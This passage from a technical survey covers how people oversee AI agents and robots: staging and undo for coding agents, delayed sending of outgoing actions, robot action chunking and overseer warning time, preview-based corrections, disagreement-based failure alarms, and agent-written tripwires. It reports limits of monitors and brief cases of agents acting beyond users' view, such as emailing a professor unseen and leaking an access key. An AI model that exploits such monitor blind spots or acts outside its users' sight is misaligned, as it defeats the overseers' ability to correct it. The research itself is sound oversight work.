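- **Staging:** when the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original untouched. The agent sees the changed version and carries on. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and accepts or discards them, which the agent cannot do itself.
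- **Snapshots:** YoloFS saves the state after each command and shows the agent what the command changed, so the agent can go back if the result looks wrong.
- **Permission for sensitive access:** reading a password or key is irreversible, because the agent cannot unread it. YoloFS can block such a read until the user decides.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the damage went through in ten tasks, and in the other task the agent asked the user first. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, so the user would have had to spot them in the final review. The test had no real users, and the projects had at most 41 lines of code, so missing files were easier to notice than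 they would be in a large project.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% vs. 98%) and needed the user 0.4 times per task on average instead of 0.9. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, so staging is not the only way to reduce interruptions.

Checkpoints help even if their timing isn't ideal. *RippleCP* (2026) ran coding agents to the same failure with and without a saved checkpoint, and found that nearly all of the benefit came from having a checkpoint rather than its timing.

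Undoing an agent's mistake can also destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on another person's behalf, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The later edit disappeared every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when the edits overlapped. An undo function should therefore check for later changes before restoring anything.

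Actions that reach the outside world call for a different technique, because the agent's owner can't restore a customer's inbox or a bank's ledger from a backup. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that payments and messages often can't be literally undone. Resetting the agent doesn't reverse them either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that developers can always roll back the agent's own context but can only partly roll back the state of the world. An agent reset to a point before a refund may have no record of it and could send the money again.

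For these actions, the software can delay sending. Chen, Dong and colleagues propose a system called Cordon for cases like the leaked access key. It keeps local changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. Cordon checks the whole task before releasing anything, so it can trace the key from the logs through the summary to the Slack message. In a test of 45 risky workflows, it caught all 45 violations before they took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences caught 14. Cordon was designed for workflows of this kind, so the comparison probably favours it.

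*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines delay and undo. It holds back effects that can wait and lets reversible ones happen immediately, with a compensating action ready if the task fails. It releases irreversible effects only when the task is final.

Delayed sending would have suited the students whose agent emailed a professor without showing them the message, since nothing else in the task depended on the email being sent. It works less well when the agent needs a response to continue, such as an answer from a customer or a confirmation number for a payment. In those cases the agent has to act in the middle of the task, and the overseer needs to see the action before it runs.

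## How a robot commits to its next movements

A robot arm can't hold its movements for review the way an email program can hold a message, and some of the damage it does, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. How much reliable warning an overseer gets depends on how far ahead the robot's policy commits to its movements.

### Why policies output chunks

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. These models are too slow to generate one movement at a time. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, say a single run takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the motor controllers in the joints need a new target position every 20 milliseconds or less.

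A policy therefore outputs an action chunk, which the arm can carry out while the policy computes the next one. Chunks also make movement steadier. An arm can often reach its goal in several ways, such as over or under an obstacle. A policy that chose again at every step could keep switching between them, making the arm jerk.

Four quantities describe how a robot uses its chunks:

- The control period (Δt) is the time from one action to the next. A robot that makes 50 movements a second has a control period of 20 milliseconds.
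- The prediction horizon (H) is the number of actions in a chunk.
- The execution horizon (s) is the number of actions the robot runs from a chunk before the next chunk takes over.
- The inference delay (d) is the number of control periods that pass between taking a camera image and having the chunk computed from it. If the computation takes δ milliseconds, d is δ / Δt, rounded down.

In the headset system, H was 30, s was 10 and the control period was 50 milliseconds.

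### Which part of a chunk runs

In the simplest arrangement, called synchronous, the robot runs s actions, stops, takes a new image and waits for the next chunk. Each chunk then starts from an up-to-date image, but the arm stands still during every computation, while objects around it may keep moving. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick a cube off a conveyor belt using π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. With s set to 10, the synchronous versions succeeded in 20% of trials, while versions that computed during the motion succeeded in 60–75%.

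In asynchronous execution, the robot computes the next chunk of actions while its arm is still moving. The arm never has to wait, but the first actions of each new chunk are out of date by the time the chunk is ready.

Suppose a robot carries out 50 actions a second. Its policy outputs them in chunks of 50 and starts computing a new chunk after every 25 actions. Each computation takes 300 milliseconds, which is realistic: *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 303 milliseconds for π0.5 on a consumer graphics card and 80 on a much faster one. Each action lasts 20 milliseconds, so the delay d is 300 / 20, or 15 actions. The table follows one chunk, with its actions numbered from 0 at the moment the image is taken.

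| Actions | Time after the image | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 0–0.3 s | The policy is still computing, so the arm runs the previous chunk |
| 15–39 | 0.3–0.8 s | The arm runs these 25 actions |
| 40–49 | 0.8–1.0 s | The next chunk takes over and the robot discards these |

Half of the chunk never runs, so a display that drew all of it without any marking would show ten movements that the policy is going to replace.

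The policy also can't respond to anything that happens after the image until a later chunk takes over. Here it takes its next image after 0.5 seconds, and the chunk based on that image takes over at 0.8 seconds. If a cup tips over just after the first image, the arm carries on for 0.8 seconds as if the cup were upright, but if it tips just before an image, the arm responds after 0.3 seconds. Lu and colleagues show that because events happen at random moments, reaction times are spread evenly between these limits and average 0.55 seconds. In the synchronous arrangement, the same robot would react in 0.3 to 1.1 seconds, with an average of 0.7. Computing during the motion therefore removes the pauses but speeds up reactions only modestly.

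The joint controllers keep working within a chunk, but they only hold the arm to its commanded positions. As Zhang and Deng explain, the controllers can't distinguish an intended contact from an obstacle, and they push harder the further the arm is from its target, until something gives way or a limit trips.

### Real-time chunking

In asynchronous execution, consecutive chunks may not fit together. Suppose the current chunk takes the arm over an obstacle, and the new one, computed from a later image, takes it under. Either path works, but if the robot switches halfway, the arm lurches from one to the other. Averaging the two paths could steer the arm into the obstacle.

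Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, propose a solution called real-time chunking. They treat the new chunk like a photograph with a missing area, which software has to fill in to match what remains. The method has four steps:

1. **Start early.** While the arm is still running the current chunk, the robot takes an image and starts computing the next one. It forecasts the delay d from recent computations, using the longest of the last ten in the real-robot tests.
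2. **Freeze.** The next d actions of the current chunk will run before the new chunk is ready. The algorithm fixes them as the opening of the new chunk.
3. **Regenerate the rest.** The policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk, in five rounds. In each round, the algorithm compares the provisional result with the old chunk wherever the two overlap, and pulls it towards the old one. The pull is strong near the frozen part and fades further ahead.
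4. **Hand over.** As soon as the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it at the matching position and drops the rest of the old one.

The execution horizon has to satisfy:

d ≤ s ≤ H − d

The left-hand side ensures that one computation finishes before the next is due. The right-hand side ensures that the old chunk still has d actions left when a computation starts, so that the arm doesn't run out of movements. In the example, s can be from 15 to 35.

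The weight W sets how strongly the algorithm pulls action i of the new chunk towards the old one:

- W = 1 if i < d
- W = c × (eᶜ − 1) / (e − 1) if d ≤ i < H − s
- W = 0 if i ≥ H − s

where c = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1), and e is about 2.718.

The first line covers the frozen actions, and the last covers actions beyond the end of the old chunk, where there is nothing to match. In between, c falls in equal steps from just under 1 to just above 0, and the exponential makes the weight fall faster than c. In the example, actions 0 to 14 have a weight of 1. Action 15 has a weight of 0.78, action 20 has 0.15, and action 24, the last one that overlaps, has 0.005. From action 25 onwards, the old chunk no longer constrains the policy.

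Black and colleagues let the weights fade because the future is less certain further ahead, so a new image should be able to change later actions more. They also tried freezing the first d actions and giving the later ones no weight, but this worked less well, especially when d was small, because a few frozen actions did not keep the new chunk consistent with the previous one.

### What an overseer can count on

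When a computation starts, the frozen actions are committed and everything after them is tentative. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) divides the tentative part into a "soft-conditioning window" that is biased towards the old chunk and a "free tail" that isn't. An overseer could reasonably expect the first few tentative actions to run roughly as shown, but the free tail may change completely.

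At 50 movements a second, a delay of 300 milliseconds freezes 15 actions, or 0.3 seconds of movement. If the robot computes on a fixed schedule, the committed stretch is longest just after a new chunk takes over, when the next 25 actions (0.5 seconds) will all run. It shrinks to 0.3 seconds by the time the next computation starts, and to zero by the time the next chunk takes over.

An overseer who needs a second to respond is therefore too late to stop any committed action. If they object to the first frozen action as soon as it appears, the arm will have made 50 movements before their stop takes effect, and only the first 15 were certain when they looked. The tentative part doesn't help much either. A chunk covers the second that follows the image, but it isn't ready until 0.3 seconds into that second, so the display never reaches more than 0.7 seconds ahead.

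A stop button connected to the motor controllers can still interrupt a frozen action. The 0.3 seconds could be enough for a program that checks each chunk for collisions and responds within a few control periods. A person has to judge the general direction of the movement, unless the designer gives them more time.

One way to do that is to slow the robot down. At 25 actions a second, the 25 that are certain after a handover last a full second. The frozen part still lasts about 0.3 seconds, because the computation takes as long as before, but the arm covers about half the distance in that time. However, a slower robot may fail at tasks with moving objects. When Li and colleagues raised the rate from 20 to 30 actions a second on the fast conveyor belt, one method's success rate rose from 13% to 93% and another's from 0% to 33%.

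The designer could also show each chunk for a second before running it. But every action would then rely on an image at least 1.3 seconds old, and the robot would have to freeze 65 actions instead of 15. If it still started a computation every 25 actions, each chunk would need at least 90 actions, or 1.8 seconds. Li and colleagues found that chunks of about one second worked best in two sets of simulated tasks with moving objects. With longer chunks, the robot kept following a plan made before the object moved.

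Even the frozen part is only as reliable as the forecast of the delay. If a computation takes longer than expected, the arm finishes the frozen actions and continues with later actions from the old chunk. The new chunk matches those only loosely, so the arm may jump when the new chunk arrives. For the mobile robot in the real-robot tests, the model took 97 of the 139 milliseconds of delay, and the network, image processing and other steps took the rest. A team that marks frozen actions as certain on a display should therefore record how often the real delay exceeds the forecast.

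### How well it works

Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking in simulation, on 12 tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing. The policy output eight actions at a time, and the delay ranged from zero to four. They ran 2,048 trials for each combination of method and delay. Real-time chunking handled delays best, and its lead over the other methods grew as delays got longer.

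*PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the same tasks, in which the method's success rate still fell from 89% at a delay of one action to 62% at four. Simply switching to each new chunk as it arrived gave 75% and 49% at the same delays.

For the real-robot tests, Black and colleagues used π0.5 on two-armed robots. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. They ran 480 trials over 28 hours of robot time, and in some trials they added 100 or 200 milliseconds to the normal delay. They measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

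Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, and adding delay did not reduce its throughput. The synchronous robot became steadily slower. Two methods that average overlapping chunks could not run with the added delay because the arms shook enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. Even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, real-time chunking finished tasks sooner than the synchronous robot, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. However, each task and setting had only ten trials, and the tests measured task performance, so they don't show whether an overseer could predict the movements better.

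The method itself adds some delay, because each round of refinement requires an extra calculation. On the same graphics card, the model took 97 milliseconds with the method and 76 without it. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, avoid this added delay by moving the work into training. They show the policy the first few actions of a recorded movement, varying the number, and train it to continue from there. In simulation, this version did better than the original at delays of two or more actions. On real robots that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, it performed about as well as the original and cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. A shorter delay means a shorter frozen part, so the robot reacts sooner, but fewer of the actions the overseer sees are certain.

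### Planning for the moment of handover

Real-time chunking makes successive chunks fit together, but each one still starts from an old image. Several newer methods try to correct for this.

*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMAC, a method that changes what the policy learns without adding delay. In ordinary training, the policy learns to get every action in a chunk right, including the first d, which the robot will take from the previous chunk anyway. REMAC leaves a random number of opening actions out of the training score, so training focuses on the part of the chunk that will run.

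Another approach, *VLASH* (2025), uses the frozen actions to predict where the arm will be at the handover. It adds those movements to the arm's current position and gives the policy the result in place of the current position. The policy then plans from the predicted position, but still uses the old image.

In *FutureRTC*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) predict the image as well. Their software takes the features that the policy extracts from the old image and shifts them according to how the arm is about to move. It doesn't generate a picture. They compared these methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with π0.5 as the policy. The table shows the share of tasks completed at the shortest and longest delays.

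| Method | Delay of 5 actions | Delay of 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Switching without any correction | 89.5% | 68.3% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 73.7% |
| Real-time chunking, learned in training | 89.4% | 74.0% |
| REMAC | 90.8% | 73.9% |
| VLASH | 88.0% | 74.5% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 88.5% |

The researchers reproduced two of the competing methods themselves (REMAC and the version of real-time chunking learned in training), and this may have favoured their own method. But a further test supports their explanation. When they gave the policy the true image and arm position from the moment of handover, which is possible only in an experiment, it completed 96.6% of tasks at every delay. Almost all the loss therefore came from out-of-date information.

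This matters for a designer who wants to delay chunks so that an overseer can check them first. With FutureRTC, increasing the delay from 5 actions to 20 lowered performance by less than 6 percentage points, compared with 16 for real-time chunking. But the researchers acknowledge that their prediction may be less accurate when other things move independently, because it relies mainly on the robot's own motion. It cannot anticipate someone reaching across the table, which is when an overseer is most likely to be needed.

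The method of Zhu and colleagues selects among several candidate chunks instead of trying to predict. The policy computes the candidates from the old image, four of them in the main simulations. One control period before the handover, the software takes a new image and picks the candidate that best agrees with what the policy would now do. In the simulated throwing and catching tasks, this raised success at a delay of four actions from 62% to 77%. On three real-robot tasks, success rose from 60% to 82%, compared with switching without any correction. However, the robot commits to its next chunk later. An overseer's display could show the frozen actions with the same certainty as before, but it could show only the candidates for what follows until just before one of them starts.

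### Predictable or responsive

A long execution horizon makes a robot easier to predict, because more of each chunk runs as shown, but it also slows the robot's response to changes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *React When You Need To*, measured both effects with a robot arm that made 30 movements a second. They varied the gap between the end of one computation and the start of the next.

In one task, the arm had to pick up a cube and carry it past an obstacle to a plate. The obstacle either stayed still or was a person's hand that kept moving into the arm's path. In the other task, someone kept moving the plate while the arm tried to put an object on it. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

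| Gap between computations | Picks up the cube (still obstacle) | Avoids the moving hand | Places the object on the moving plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 30% |
| 5 actions (0.17 s) | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| 45 actions (1.5 s) | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Varies with the scene | 100% | 100% | 85% |

With a gap of 1.5 seconds, the arm picked up the cube every time but never avoided the hand. With no gap, it usually avoided the hand but couldn't pick up the cube, because constant switching between chunks disturbed the fine movements of the grasp. The gripper tended to press on the cube and push it away.

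The last row is the researchers' own method, which computes a new chunk early if the scene changes. Up to 15 times a second, a small program compares the current image with the one used to compute the current chunk, and estimates how much the change should alter the robot's movements. The researchers set a threshold that 90% of estimates from undisturbed recordings stay below. If two estimates in a row exceed it, the robot immediately starts computing a new chunk and blends it into the old one. Otherwise, it uses as much of each chunk as it can. In one trial, the arm was following a new chunk 0.2 seconds after a person pushed the plate.

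This largely resolves the conflict for the robot, but not for the overseer. While nothing changes, the preview is long and mostly accurate. When a hand enters the scene, the policy may replace everything beyond the next five actions, leaving only 0.17 seconds of committed movement just when the overseer most wants to know what the arm will do. A display for such a robot should mark only those five actions as committed, even when the scene is calm. Where people move within the arm's reach, the overseer also needs an automatic stop that doesn't depend on the preview.

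A fixed long horizon would keep the preview steady, but the arm would continue along the displayed path towards the hand. A fixed long horizon suits a fenced-off workspace where little moves except the robot.

Replanning early helps only if the trigger is well chosen. Li and colleagues tested a method that shortens the executed part of a chunk when the policy is uncertain, and it never beat the best fixed horizon. A policy may be uncertain because two ways of grasping a cube are equally good, in which case a new image doesn't help. It may also be confident just before an object moves away, when replanning early would help.

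The best fixed horizon varies as well. In the simulations by Black, Galliker and Levine, real-time chunking always did better with a shorter execution horizon. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, it failed every attempt to pick up the cube when the obstacle was still. Li and colleagues found that the best horizon differed even between two versions of the same policy. On the conveyor belt, the policy did best with s set to 5 after 1,000 training steps, and with s set to 15 after 5,000 steps. The later version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so if it planned again too soon, it observed almost the same scene, predicted the same slow start and never sped up. A team that retrains its policy therefore has to choose s again, and should then recalculate how much time its overseers have.

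## Stepping in before a robot makes a mistake

An operator who can see a robot's next movements may be able to take over before it does anything wrong. Jiang and colleagues apply this idea to a real robot arm with a headset system called PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop).

### What the headset operator can catch

The headset draws the paths of the two gripper tips in the room, one in blue and one in red. The gap between the lines shows whether the gripper will be open or closed. The researchers chose a headset because depth is hard to judge when a flat screen shows the path over a camera image.

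Only the first half-second of the 1.5-second path is committed, so the operator's chance of stopping a mistake depends on how early it appears in the path. If the policy predicts the same wrong movement every time, that movement first appears between 1 and 1.5 seconds before the arm makes it. If the policy switches to the wrong movement only in its last prediction, the movement appears less than half a second ahead. The table shows how many mistakes an operator could stop before the first wrong movement, assuming mistakes start at random moments.

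| Intervention latency | Policy predicts the mistake consistently | Mistake appears only in the latest path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | All | About half |
| 0.75 s | All | None |
| 1.25 s | About half | None |
| 2 s | None | None |

The time the policy takes to compute each path would lower these figures. But an operator who misses the first wrong movement may still stop the arm before it does any harm, because an arm heading for the wrong cup has to travel some distance before touching it.

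The preview is therefore best at revealing steady mistakes. In one task, the robot had to put a pot on the stove, place a carrot in it and close the lid. The operator took over when the previewed path led towards the pot before the gripper had picked up the carrot. A sudden jerk would give no such warning. The path also covers only the gripper, so it wouldn't show that the robot's elbow was about to hit a lamp.

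The operator holds the trigger to take over and guides the arm with a hand controller. Meanwhile, the policy keeps predicting a path from the arm's current position, and the headset shows that path without the arm following it. When the path looks right, the operator releases the trigger and the policy resumes control immediately. The operator can take as long as they need to judge this preview, because the arm stays under their control until they let go.

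### What the corrections teach the robot

PHIL also uses the corrections to retrain the policy. Every prediction that the operator overrides becomes a rejected chunk, and the software pairs it with the 30 actions the arm carried out from the same position. If the operator holds the trigger for two seconds, the policy makes four predictions. The operator accepts the last one by letting go, which leaves three pairs.

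Training then adjusts the policy to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × (error on rejected chunk − error on corrected chunk))

"Error" is how badly the policy reproduces a chunk, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. The loss is 0.69 if the policy reproduces both chunks equally well, and falls towards zero as the policy becomes better at reproducing the corrected chunk than the rejected one. Training also continues on the original demonstrations so that the policy doesn't forget the task.

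Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger, an established method in which the operator watches the robot without a headset and takes over when an error occurs or looks likely. The policy then learns to imitate the corrections. For each policy, task and number of demonstrations, they collected five episodes of corrections with the preview and five without it, and tested each retrained policy 25 times.

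A diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random numbers, had an average success rate across the tasks of 70.3% with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For X-VLA, a pretrained VLA, the averages were 76.9% with PHIL and 57.8% with HG-DAgger. These figures measure how well the retrained robot worked on its own, not how many accidents the preview prevented while the operator was watching.

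These results also combine the effects of two changes, since PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in both the preview and the training method. The researchers separated these effects in a further test with the diffusion policy and the fewest demonstrations. Each figure in the table is an average over four tasks, with 100 runs in total. Without any corrections, the policy succeeded in 16% of runs.

| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixture of both |
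|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Prefer corrections to rejected chunks (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

With ordinary imitation, the preview led to only three more successes in 100 runs, which could easily be chance. The new training method did worse than imitation when the operator making corrections had no preview, but it produced a large gain when the operator had one.

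The mixture of two episodes with the preview and three without gave the best results for imitation but left the PHIL-trained policy worse than if nobody had corrected it. Operators who use a preview will still sometimes step in late, so a team that can't keep late corrections out of its data may be better off with ordinary imitation.

Early corrections did have one clear advantage under ordinary imitation, because they led to fewer unnecessary recovery movements. A policy trained on late corrections also learns recovery movements, and may make them when nothing is wrong. In 120 successful runs, policies trained on corrections made without the preview made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for policies trained on corrections made with it.

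### Why people wait too long

An overseer who sees a mistake early won't necessarily act early. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) tested a robot whose face is a screen with two large eyes. The pupils show a mirror image of whatever the robot is looking at, such as the bottle it is about to pick up.

The 33 participants asked the robot to put an object on a plate and said "stop" if it made a mistake. The researchers had set up the robot to choose the wrong object in some trials and the wrong plate in others. Each person did three trials with the reflections and three with plain eyes.

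On average, participants stopped the mistaken robot after 9.47 seconds with the reflections and 10.32 seconds without them. Timing began when the robot started its action, so these averages include several seconds before the mistake was visible. They also combine early and late mistakes, which the next table shows separately.

| Mistake | Average stop, plain eyes | Average stop, reflections | Slowest stop, plain eyes | Slowest stop, reflections |
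|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.52 s | 4.66 s | 12.73 s | 9.44 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.76 s | 14.58 s | 19.61 s | 17.71 s |

The gain could have been much larger, because the robot looked at the wrong plate long before it moved there. One participant stopped it after 4.29 seconds, whereas nobody stopped it in under 14 seconds when it had plain eyes. Krüger and colleagues observed that most participants seemed to notice the early glance but waited for the arm's movement to confirm it before intervening.

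Their hesitation was reasonable, because a robot may look at a plate while scanning the table, and the researchers had deliberately not explained the eyes. Participants also had only a few minutes with the robot, so practice might make them faster. A team that wants early stops should tell overseers which part of a preview shows that the robot has committed to an action, and what is enough reason to stop it.

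People also hesitate when they supervise simulated cars. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that human experts sometimes failed to react in time. In other cases, the experts saw a mistake developing but may have waited to see whether the car would recover. Some took over too late to prevent a crash. The researchers suggest that delays may grow as a policy improves, because people come to trust it with small errors.

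Late interventions also teach a robot less. If a driver grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the road. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on three equal-sized sets of corrections that differed in delay. A program decided when to intervene, because the humanoid was too hard for people to control. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Runs failed about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

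Their remedy is to record how late each intervention was. The expert rates it on a four-point scale, from a minor slip to a crash that nobody could still prevent, and can do this after all the data has been collected. Training then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that made an expert intervene must have been worse than one that an equally tolerant or stricter expert let pass. From many such comparisons, the software learns how bad each action is and trains the policy to avoid bad ones.

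On a motorway, 34% of runs with this method ended in a crash or with the car off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with rough guesses, the rate was 58%. At an intersection, the rate fell only slightly, from 45% to 40%. All of these tests were in simulation, but the rating would be easy to add to any robot's intervention log.

### Disagreement between chunks as an alarm

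If people tend to step in late, a program could alert them or stop the robot automatically. One warning sign is disagreement between the policy's predictions of the same movement, which takes almost no computation to check. Successive action chunks overlap, so the policy predicts many movements at least twice. These predictions roughly agree while the policy follows a consistent plan, but often differ when it becomes erratic.

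Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measure the disagreement as the average squared difference over the overlap:

E = sum of (old prediction − new prediction)² / ((H − s) × D)

Here H − s is the number of overlapping actions and D is the number of values in each action, such as the gripper's position along three axes. Suppose a chunk has five actions and the robot runs two before switching, so three overlap. Suppose also that each action contains only the gripper's left-to-right position in centimetres.

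| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chunk | 12 | 14 | 16 | |
| New chunk that keeps to the plan | 12 | 15 | 16 | (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.33 |
| New chunk that turns back | 10 | 8 | 6 | (4 + 36 + 100) / 3 = 46.7 |

A high value doesn't always mean the robot is failing. If someone moves the cup to the left, the robot should turn left, and an alarm based on that single value would be false. A failing robot tends to keep changing direction, so the detector should look for disagreement that persists.

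*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does this with a running average in which the latest value counts for 10% and the previous average for 90%. In the example, one change of direction raises the average from 0.33 to 5, after which it declines. If every new chunk contradicts the last, the average rises to 5, 9, 13 and then 16. An alarm set at 15 would not go off for the moved cup, but it would go off at the failing robot's fourth contradiction. With a new chunk every half-second, that is 1.5 seconds after the first contradiction. Smoothing therefore reduces false alarms but delays real ones, and the arm keeps moving during the delay.

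The detector also divides the disagreement by the arm's speed, because a one-centimetre error matters more when the robot is slowly inserting a plug than when it is moving quickly across the table.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of using this disagreement as an alarm for such policies. Its method, STAC, has the policy generate a batch of possible chunks at each step and compares that batch statistically with the previous step's, since two single chunks may differ by chance. STAC adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

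A team can set the threshold from successful runs, for example by recording 100 of them and choosing a value that about 95 stay below. Agia and colleagues prove that a method of this kind keeps false alarms at or below the chosen rate, here 5% of successful runs, as long as the new runs resemble the recorded ones. A robot that does 200 successful runs a day could still produce ten false alarms. The guarantee does not limit how many failures the alarm misses.

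STAC cannot detect when a robot is consistently wrong, such as when it repeatedly puts an object in the wrong place. The researchers paired it with a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the task is progressing. Together they detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either one alone. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to hit something.

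Later detectors avoid generating many chunks. Seligmann and colleagues compare only the chunks the policy produces anyway, and also check whether the model's internal state looks unlike anything in its training data. This adds one to three milliseconds to each prediction. They could run STAC only on recordings, because generating 32 chunks each time was too slow for the large policies they tested.

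The researchers scored how well the combined alarm separated failing runs from successful ones on six real tasks, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with X-VLA but between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5, so an alarm that works with one policy may not work as well with another. The combined alarm can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, and the researchers warn against relying on it alone around people.

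ActProbe considers the size of the planned movements as well as the disagreement, because oversized corrections often come before a failure. A small neural network, trained on successful and failed runs, uses both to estimate the probability of failure. In simulation, using only the first quarter of each run, it gave a failing run a higher score than a successful one about 76% of the time. On a real humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton, it judged only 11 of 24 runs correctly, about as many as guessing would. The two other detectors that Huang and colleagues tested judged only one and five runs correctly. They had trained ActProbe in simulation on a different robot, so the result mainly shows that a team should calibrate a detector on its own robot.

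Real-time chunking could weaken all of these alarms, because it hides some of the disagreement the detector measures. A team that uses both should set the threshold with real-time chunking on and check that failures still trigger the alarm.

### A program that interrupts the robot

An alarm based on the policy's predictions may miss a danger that the policy does not account for, such as a person walking up to the robot. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the scene instead.

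In this set-up, a large AI model is the agent and decides what the robot should do, while a robot policy carries out the movements. Normally the agent gets control back only when the policy has finished. In the new system, the agent writes a short program, called a tripwire, whenever its plans require monitoring something different. The program runs alongside the policy. It can use a small vision-language model to locate a person and a depth camera to measure the distance, then compare the result with earlier checks. If the person comes too close, the software halts the policy partway through a chunk of movements and holds the robot still. It then wakes the agent and gives it a reason, such as "person 0.6 m away, closing at 0.3 m/s".

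The researchers tested this in 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person blocks the robot's way, moves objects or works nearby. They compared it with the same agent without tripwires, which chose how long to run the policy each time, from 1 to 16 seconds. They measured safety as the share of scenes without any contact, counting only the 150 scenes that at least one tested method could solve with nobody there. With the strongest policy, tripwires raised safety from 61.3% to 81.3%, as scenes with contact fell from 58 to 28. Task success rose from 31.0% to 38.7%.

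The simulation stood still while the models were computing, so these figures assume instant reactions. On a real arm, a check took 0.24 seconds on average. A hand that appears just after the camera takes a picture is missed until the next check, so detection can take almost half a second. A hand moving at one metre per second covers nearly 50 centimetres in that time, before the arm has begun to slow down, so a tripwire set at 30 centimetres could easily fire too late.

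The real-robot results are still encouraging. The arm had to hang up a mug or a towel while a researcher blocked its path or moved the object. The agent succeeded in 25 of 40 trials with tripwires, compared with 5 without them and 1 for the policy alone.

It is risky to let an agent decide by itself what should interrupt it. When the researchers kept the agent's first tripwire for the whole run, safety fell back to 61.3%, no better than without tripwires. With GPT-6 Astra, a more expensive model, as the agent, safety was 73.8%. A fixed rule that held the robot still whenever the person was within 60 centimetres was the safest, at 86.0%, but the robot completed only 16.1% of its tasks.

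A designer could combine the two approaches by setting a fixed minimum distance that the agent cannot change and using tripwires for everything beyond it. The fixed distance would have to be short enough for the robot to do its work but long enough for the arm to stop.

### What "stop" has to do

A robot arm is already moving when an overseer stops it, and it may be holding something and may have more movements queued. The designer has to specify what happens to the current movement, any held object and any queued movements.

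To **clear the queue**, the software must discard the rest of the current chunk. It must also block any chunk the policy is still computing, or the arm will start moving again a fraction of a second later. PHIL shows that the policy can keep running, provided its output goes only to the display. If the robot uses real-time chunking, the software should also delete the old chunk before restarting, because the method would otherwise pull the new movements towards the ones the overseer has just rejected.

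In a hold, the arm brakes and keeps its position. It should do this before anyone decides what to do next. In the real-robot tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent needed 4.3 seconds on average to choose its next step, and an arm that kept moving until then would have made the tripwire pointless. But holding is wrong if the arm is already pressing on someone's hand, because the joint controllers would keep pushing.

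A robot sometimes has to retreat, because standing still doesn't always prevent contact. Even under the fixed 60-centimetre rule, 14% of the scenes ended in contact. In another scene, a person mopped the floor towards the robot, and the agent backed it out of the way before resuming the task. Retreating has its own risks, so the robot needs to detect what is behind it. The simulated robot had two cameras on its back for this purpose. An arm without such cameras can usually retrace its last few movements, because that space was free a moment ago.

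How a robot should stop when it is holding an object depends on why the overseer stopped it. When a participant in the Mirror Eyes study said "stop", the robot put down whatever it was holding and then stopped. That works if the robot has picked up the wrong bottle, but it could injure someone if the robot is about to set the bottle down on their fingers. The designer could provide one command that makes the robot put the object down before stopping and another that freezes the arm at once, and make the freeze command easier to reach.

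The robot also needs a rule for starting again. In one mug trial, the agent resumed the policy once no hand had been in view for two seconds. The fixed rule stopped the robot when the person came within 60 centimetres, but let it resume only after the person had stayed more than 70 centimetres away for one second. Without that margin, a person standing at the limit could make the robot repeatedly stop and restart.

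## Approving a language agent's plan and checking that it is followed

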